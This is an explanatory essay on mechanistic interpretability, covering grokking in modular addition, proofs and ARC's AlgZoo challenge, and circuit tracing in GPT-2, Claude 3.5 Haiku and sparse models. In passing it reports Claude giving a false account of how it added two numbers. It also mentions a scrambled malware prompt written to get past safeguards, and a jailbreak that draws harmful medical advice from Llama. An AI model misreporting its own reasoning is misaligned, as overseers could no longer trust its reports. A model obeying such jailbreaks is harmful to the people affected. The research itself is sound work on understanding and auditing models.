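In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

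The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the held-out test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A network that had only memorised the training pairs could not have answered the test pairs, so it must have found a general method.

### Numbers as angles

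Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. On a clock face, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 9 is at 270°. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum on the clock, because angles wrap around at 360° just as the numbers wrap around at 12.

The network represents an angle A by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. It can't add angles directly, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

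cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The network then gives every possible answer c, at angle C, a score:

score(c) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. Here is 9 + 7 on a 12-hour clock:

- 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. 7 is at 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5.
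- The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5.
- The sine of the sum is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87.
- A point with these coordinates is at 120°, the position of 4. The score for 4 is (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1.
- The score for 5, at 150°, is (−0.5) × (−0.87) + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.87.

The right answer wins by only a small margin, and with 113 numbers on the circle, its neighbours would score 0.998. The network widens the margin by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. For example, a second clock could put each number 150° after the previous one instead of 30°. The table shows the sum of the scores from the two clocks.

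| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 30° clock | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on the 150° clock | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The margin over the runner-up rises from 0.13 to 1. The trained network used five circles. Neighbouring numbers were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart on them, respectively, where one step is 1/113 of a turn. These five step sizes are the network's key frequencies.

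### The evidence for this account

Any table of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, but a table without a regular pattern needs waves of nearly every frequency. Nanda and colleagues split the network's vectors for the 113 numbers into waves of 56 frequencies. Only six were present in significant amounts, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of waves at those five frequencies.

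Most of the neurons fitted the account too. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

The researchers then removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing any other did not increase it. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, apparently because the rest of the output was noise that slightly interfered with the answer.

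This is strong evidence that the network relies on these circles. But Nanda and colleagues went too far when they wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. The formula for the scores left 5% of their variation unexplained, 79 neurons didn't fit well, and nobody had yet explained how the neuron layer combined the waves.

### How the circuit grew before the jump

Once the researchers knew which frequencies the finished network used, they looked for them in earlier versions. They measured how well each version did using only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training pairs without them.

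For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on both training and test pairs barely changed. The test loss then dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which had badly hampered the general method.

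Training included weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking every parameter. The general method needs smaller parameters than memorised answers do, so weight decay favoured it and eventually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks never switched from memorised answers to the general method.

Someone who only tested this network would have seen no progress for about 8,000 passes, while the circuit that later solved the task was forming. That is a good argument for looking inside. But looking inside would not have warned the researchers of the jump in test performance, because they had to study the finished network before they knew what to measure. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

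Later work explains why different networks end up with different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network with a modulus of 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of waves. The wave that starts largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate. The theory mostly covers neurons that square their input, which ordinary neurons do not. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis describes the parameters as waves from the start, and so presupposes that waves suit the task. It tries instead to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

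### The Clock and the Pizza

The trigonometric identities multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which is awkward for a neuron because it adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Attention can multiply, because a head scales what it copies by how well the keys match. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in which attention always copied equally from both numbers. These networks still learned to add, with a modulus of 59, but by a different method, which the researchers named the Pizza algorithm. They gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described.

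A Pizza network averages the two points. On the 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 and 1 + 3 both equal 4. The midpoint of 9 and 7 is at 240°, the average of 270° and 210°. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is at 60°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Doubling either angle gives 120°, the position of 4. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the lines divide the circle like cuts in a pizza.

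The neurons can double an angle t by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The resulting score is:

score(c) = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer gets a score of zero. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. Using several circles helps because different pairs are nearly opposite on each one. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got them all right.

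When the researchers also gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. But only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the researchers left the others mostly unexplained. A complete explanation of one network might therefore not apply to another that learned the same task from the same data.

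### What the neurons do

Zhong and colleagues ran every input through the neuron layer and confirmed that it doubles angles, but this doesn't explain how the layer does this. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons in a Pizza network jointly estimate the area under a curve.

Each neuron shifts the midpoint's angle by its own offset φ, takes the cosine and replaces negative values with zero. Its connections to the possible answers follow a wave shifted by 2φ. The neurons' offsets lie fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like measuring an area with thin rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral:

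∫ ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 + φ)) × cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C)

The integral covers one full turn of φ, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This works because a wave with its negative half cut off contains a smaller wave of twice the frequency, and the connections to the answers pick out that smaller wave. In the researchers' main network, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. They also trained 150 other networks, and in 100 of the 151, every neuron's input had the same main frequency as its output, as the explanation requires.

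Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula described this network's outputs better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variation instead of 86%. The Pizza method is weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite, but each neuron also has a weaker wave at twice its main frequency, which raises the right answer's score in those cases. A network can therefore use the Pizza method internally and still produce outputs that fit the Clock formula better.

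### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the neurons in one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs formed nearly the same disc of midpoints. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

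If that is right, Nanda and colleagues correctly described how their network represents numbers and scores answers, but not the step in between. Their ablations did not reveal this, because they mainly tested which frequencies the network relied on, not how it combined them.

Some of the same researchers had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each circle in a network likewise narrows down the answer. In the example above, the 30° clock favours 3, 4 and 5, the 150° clock favours 4, 9 and 11, and only 4 is on both lists. McCracken and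 colleagues prove that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

The explanation has been harder to extend to other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed a general version for a family of operations, including ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, other researchers then trained networks on reordering under identical conditions and found that the networks worked differently.

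Modular multiplication also seemed to need a messier algorithm, because the networks appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the algorithm looked messy because researchers had been splitting the activations into the wrong kind of wave. The network uses a kind of logarithm to turn multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, whose remainder is 5, the same as the remainder of 2 × 6 = 12. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies matter.

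### Proofs as a test of understanding

The Clock shows that an explanation can pass several tests and still contain a wrong step. A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove something about the network's behaviour on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

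These networks have one attention head and no neuron layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, so nearly all its attention goes to the largest number, which it copies to the output.

Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. This requires no understanding, and it becomes impossible for longer lists. Someone who understands the network can avoid most of this computation. Gross and colleagues proved, for instance, that the network must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. Knowing that the order of the numbers barely matters reduces the computation further.

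A valid proof must assume the worst case for any part of the network it doesn't cover. A proof based on an incomplete explanation therefore guarantees a lower minimum accuracy. The table gives averages for three kinds of proof.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
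| Also treat many small numbers together, using the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of similar length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

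The falling guarantees are a problem even for these very simple networks. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of four matrices with a simple approximation, every error was small, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so it guaranteed nothing. The errors mostly don't combine that way, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why not. Yip and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They could prove only that the error between their integral and what the neurons computed was at most 48% to 70%, when the true error was 3% to 5%.

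A weak guarantee can therefore come from a good explanation. It might be better to ask for an accurate estimate instead of a proof.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, takes this approach. In January 2026 it responded to the debate over complete reverse-engineering by publishing *AlgZoo*, a set of networks for others to explain. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update the same few neurons after each number.

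ARC defines explaining a network as deducing an estimate of its accuracy from its parameters, without running examples. An estimate passes the practical test if it is at least as close to the truth as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. A stricter test, surprise accounting, counts in bits everything that had to be checked for the explanation and could have turned out differently. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

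The smallest network ARC describes has 10 parameters and two neurons, and it reads lists of two numbers. Studying it allowed ARC to set the parameters of a perfect version by hand. If the neurons hold p and q, which start at 0, then reading a number x changes them to:

p′ = ReLU(q − p + x) and q′ = ReLU(p − q − x)

On the list 3, 5, the neurons' values go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (2, 0). The scores are p − q = 2 for the first position and q − p = −2 for the second, so the network outputs the first, which holds the smaller number. In effect, it subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign.

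The trained network does nearly the same, but in some cases it weights the two numbers slightly differently, by about one part in 2,000. It therefore gets roughly one list in 13,000 wrong, when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC worked out this rate in a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists. The explanation took about 40 bits: 14 to check the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 to compare pairs of weights, and 22 to establish two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about as many bits to make those weights so nearly equal.

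One network with 32 parameters processes lists of three items and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network. It used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

ARC has not completely understood a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, which reads lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking every case is impractical because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC has approximate descriptions of five neurons. One tracks the largest positive number so far, ignoring the most recent number, and several others depend on the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match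 most of them to the neurons it had designed. It also had no account of how the errors in its approximations add up.

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Two people have since posted partial explanations online. One closely fitted the activations of four neurons with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that the 16 activations follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the angle along the spiral indicates a position. Neither included the estimate ARC had asked for, so the largest network ARC considers more or less explained is still the one with 32 parameters.

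### What success on a small network would settle

The network that adds has about 500 times as many parameters as the one ARC can't explain, yet researchers understand it much better, so size is evidently not the main difficulty. Addition has a neat mathematical structure, and 512 neurons were probably far more than the task needed. ARC's network has only 16 neurons, while the readable version ARC built has 22, so the smaller network may rely on superposition, which worried Olah more than model size did. A larger network trained on the same task might be easier to read.

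So failure on the 432-parameter network would not prove that larger networks cannot be explained, but it would make complete reverse-engineering look less achievable. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, and ARC argues that anyone who wants to understand a language model fully must practically be able to explain networks like these first.

Success would show that estimates deduced from a network's parameters can compete with testing, even when nobody knew the network's structure in advance. This would matter most for rare failures, such as a lie that a model tells on one prompt in a billion. It would not show that the method works on larger networks, especially if people had to apply it by hand. ARC wants an algorithm that deduces these estimates automatically. It admits that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this, since the algorithm would not necessarily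 produce an explanation people can read.

Even a method that worked on networks of any size would need a precise statement of what to estimate. That statement is easy to write for sums and lists, where anyone can check the right answer, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a deliberate lie.

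## How much of a language model's computation can be traced?

A language model does many things besides adding numbers and searching lists, all with the same parameters. Researchers have explained some of these behaviours, first in a small model from 2019 and later in commercial models. The share they have explained depends on what is measured, which could be the model's score on one task, the computation behind a single answer, or all of the network's parameters.

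### Finding the right name in GPT-2 small

The best-known early success is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

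The researchers, most of them at the safety lab Redwood Research, worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's activations with ones from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change travel only along chosen paths. This showed which heads affected the answer directly, and they then looked for the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups.

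| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by finding "went", the word that followed "John" last time |
| Subject-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
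| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against costly mistakes |
| Backup name movers | Take over if someone disables the name movers |

Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The signal that rules out "John" identifies it mostly by its position as the fourth word, rather than by the name itself.

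Wang and colleagues measured success by how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong one's. This lead averaged 3.56 in the full model, and 87% of it remained when they disabled every head outside the circuit. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's lead, so a close match is poor evidence that a circuit is complete.

In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit were complete, both should do equally badly. This held for most sets of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole lead. They also left the MLPs intact in these tests. Disabling any single MLP after the first made little difference, but disabling all of them stopped the model from doing the task, so the MLPs do something essential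 that the circuit doesn't explain.

The explanation did predict a weakness. If the model relies on repetition, repeating the right name should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

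The 87% is a share of the score on one kind of sentence, which the researchers generated from 15 templates. It does not measure how much of GPT-2 small's other behavior can be traced. A first look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, suggested that its heads behave in more complicated ways.

### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, starts from a prompt instead of a task. It produced the findings about Dallas and the rhyming rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then a commercial model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which has five steps:

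1. Build a replacement for the MLPs. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to predict what the MLPs write from what they read. It does this with a dictionary of up to 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. The original attention heads stay in place.
2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. The researchers run the original model, record where each head attends and keep those attention patterns fixed. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, they add back the difference as an "error node". The output then matches the original exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.
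3. Draw a graph of influences. The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up.
4. Prune the graph. Removing the parts that matter least to the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation.
5. Group and test. The researchers group features that play similar roles by hand. They then suppress or boost a group in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

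The replacement is not very accurate. The error in reconstructing the MLPs' output was about 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for a small 18-layer research model. Errors accumulate if the replacement runs without the corrections from step 2. When Ameisen and colleagues tested this on text where the small model predicted the next token correctly but wasn't very confident, the replacement's top choice matched the model's only half the time.

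Two scores estimate how much of the computation in a single graph passes through readable features. Suppose a feature receives inputs of 3, 2 and −1 from other features and 1 from an error node. Ignoring the signs, features supply 6/7 of its input, or 86%. The first score, completeness, averages this share over the graph, with more weight on influential nodes. The second score is stricter and counts only the influence that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. If each step preserves 86%, a chain of three steps preserves only 63%. One example graph for the small model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 on the stricter measure.

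Pruning lowers these scores further. On one prompt that called for an acronym, the graph's completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A graph small enough to read at a glance therefore leaves out much of what the method found.

The tests in step 5 are also fairly forgiving, because the researchers usually change several features together, try different ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect. Across many pairs of features, the influence they calculated from the graph correlated well (0.72) with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. But the replacement was much worse at predicting effects many layers later.

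### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The one-layer network that learned clock arithmetic had a single task. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked up addition while learning to predict text, and its graph for "36+59=" shows two main routes to the answer:

- One route estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
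- The other works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

The routes then combine, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The features for pairs work like entries in a memorised addition table. The network needs some step like this because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If a feature for "the sum is 5" took the two numbers directly as inputs, it would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But those two problems together have the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter would also activate the feature, even though neither adds up to 5.

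Interventions mostly supported the two routes. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98, which was still about the right size and ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying, so the model had described the wrong algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process.

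The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A study limited to arithmetic prompts would have missed this use, which is a good reason to start from features instead of a task.

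Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can run all 10,000 problems with two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature is active. Even so, they made numerous mistakes when they first labelled the features from samples of text. For example, they mistook a feature for the pair 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5. Mistakes would be harder to notice in the label of a feature that seems to represent harmful requests, because nobody can list every possible input for it.

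### Where the tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they highlight are successes. This estimate is their impression from prompts they chose, so it could be quite different for someone else's prompts.

Many of the failures involve attention. The method records where each head attends but not why. In one example, the model correctly answered B when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traced this answer to the letter B beside the right option, but left out how the model identified that option as right. On a sentence that repeats the name "Aunt Sally", the graph similarly shows "Sally" coming from the earlier "Sally", but not why the induction head attended there, which older methods could explain. In July 2025 Anthropic's Transformer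 Circuits Thread published a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add these explanations to the graphs.

Error nodes are a more worrying problem for safety. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's response to a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, meant to get past its safeguards. Claude refused, but the researchers could not find out why because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and was probably inaccurate on such an odd prompt, and people trying to misuse a model have good reason to write prompts like this.

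### Training a network to be readable

OpenAI tried to make networks easier to trace by changing how they are trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their parameters to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest parameters in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept, until only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

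The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model ablated. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks.

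One circuit closes quotation marks. Python programmers can put text between single or double quotes, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the output of the quote detector as its key and the type as its value.
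3. At the end of the text, the head's query is always positive. It therefore matches the opening mark, skips the words in between and copies the type to the current position.
4. A positive value raises the score of a double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit leaves 32 unexplained. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

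Gao and colleagues predicted a model's mistake from its circuit for brackets. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. With two open brackets, the average is 0.2 after ten tokens but only 0.05 after forty. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did close such lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

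The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They had a less complete understanding of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of these models' computation "remain uninterpreted".

### Whether readable networks explain ordinary ones

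Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. However, increasing a model's total number of parameters while holding the number of nonzero ones fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret.

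The approach helps with leading models only if sparse and dense networks work in similar ways. The bracket mistake is evidence that they sometimes do. Both kinds of model also predict largely the same tokens poorly. But networks can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and two networks that learned modular addition from the same data could differ internally.

Gao and colleagues tried a more direct connection by training a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. In another task, a similar change made it more likely to end a line with a colon, though the effect was weaker.

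These results show that the dense model has something corresponding to the signal, but it may compute the signal differently. A bridged sparse model is another replacement model and, like Anthropic's transcoders, it can match the original model's activations without matching its mechanisms. For now, sparse training shows that a network can learn some real tasks in a form people can read, though this takes far more compute. It doesn't show how much of an existing network's computation can be traced.

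Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and use them to learn which circuits to look for elsewhere. Training a bridged model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception, would take less compute. However, it would explain less of the dense model, and it would work only if researchers could collect examples of the behaviour.

### Explaining parameters one at a time

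Circuits for chosen tasks don't show how much of the whole network people can explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, came closer to measuring this. They randomly sampled nonzero parameters from the MLPs of four small models and tried to describe when each one matters. They set each parameter to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognising such tokens. One parameter, for example, mattered mainly around words for speech such as "called" and "shouted".

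The researchers tested each rule by removing its parameter from the model, then restoring it only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. If removing the parameter raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 3.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring the parameter everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of parameters whose rules passed on the text used to write them, and the share whose rules held up reliably on ten further samples.

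| Model | Passed on the original text | Held up on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The drop between the columns shows how easily a plausible description can fit by chance. Sparse training still made a large difference, and in the sparse models, about a quarter of the parameters with the most effect on the loss had reliable rules. But a rule only describes when a parameter matters, not what it does in those cases, so even 15% overstates how much of the algorithm anyone knows.

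The other 99.6% for Pythia may still be explainable. Single parameters are probably the wrong units in a dense network, for the same reason that polysemantic neurons are. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split the parameters of their four-layer language model into simpler components. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to run their test on such components once researchers have found good ones for dense models.

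### Handing the work to language models

People can't check millions of parameters or graphs by hand. Fully annotating one circuit-tracing graph takes one to two hours, according to Lindsey and colleagues, as cited in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Each graph explains a single token, so one person working full-time at that rate would need five to ten years to annotate a 10,000-token answer.

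Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to group features. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one. They tested the method on Google's Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. The right answer became less likely when they suppressed that group and more likely when they amplified it. In tests where a language model matched descriptions to features and texts, the automatic groups did at least about as well as groups made by people.

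Patel and colleagues also used the system for exploration, having it annotate 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. Another model picked the ten that looked most interesting, and the researchers found two of those worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North" with the word "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Gemma seemed to be representing a river already, since it went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". On arithmetic, however, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure, partly because the system does not use information about where in the network and the prompt each feature is active.

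*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the grouping and labelling of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta. The system groups neurons by which words in the prompt drive them and which outputs they promote. One language model then labels each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the label. On questions about state capitals, predictions of which words drive a group had a correlation with the truth of 0.77 using automatic labels and 0.78 using human ones. For predictions of a group's effects on the output, the correlation was 0.81 with automatic labels and 0.65 with human ones. The system also found neurons behind a jailbreak that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice.

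The question about Dallas and the circuit for Mary and John are convenient tests because researchers already know the answers, but language models may have memorized them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary and John circuit, apparently from memory, listing its name movers and inhibition heads but wrongly crediting the discovery to Anthropic. If an AI agent gave this answer after investigating the circuit, the answer might not have come from the investigation. A fair test needs unpublished circuits, and someone still has to establish the right answers for them.

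Automation removes a labour bottleneck, but it can't fill in what is missing from the graph. An automated annotator would have done no better with the scrambled malware request, where nearly every node was an error node. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main limit on automated work is the lack of good units to describe, and they hope sparse circuits can provide them.

### What coverage would change each side's view

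The figures of 87% of a score, a quarter of prompts and 15% of sampled parameters measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Researchers could produce a more useful series by applying the same test to increasingly large dense models, on prompts that outsiders picked at random. For each model, they would record how often a traced explanation predicts the effect of interventions and how many parts the explanation needs.

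The Google DeepMind team already expects to find some understandable structure and a long tail of messy computation, so raising the share of prompts that can be traced from a quarter to half would fit its view. The team would have more reason to reconsider if the errors kept shrinking as models grew. If a replacement model matched 95% of a leading model's uncertain predictions, instead of half of a small model's, that would be hard to reconcile with a large unexplained tail. The team would still want to see the explanations help with a practical task.

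A plateau would be the most worrying result for supporters of complete reverse-engineering. If the share of explained parameters in sparse models stayed near 15% despite better units and thousands of AI annotators, or fell as those models grew, the remainder would start to look irreducible. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Explaining nearly all of even one small language model, tested on text not used to write the explanations, would be strong evidence that complete reverse-engineering is feasible.

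Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a network's behavior to come from countless weak influences, so the number of features needed to explain a computation matters more to their argument than the percentage explained. Their description of networks would be wrong if a few hundred features accounted for 99% of the computation behind most answers, and largely right if each additional percentage point took thousands more features.

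None of these averages would be enough to rule out deception, because a method could explain 95% of ordinary prompts and still fail on every scrambled request for malware.

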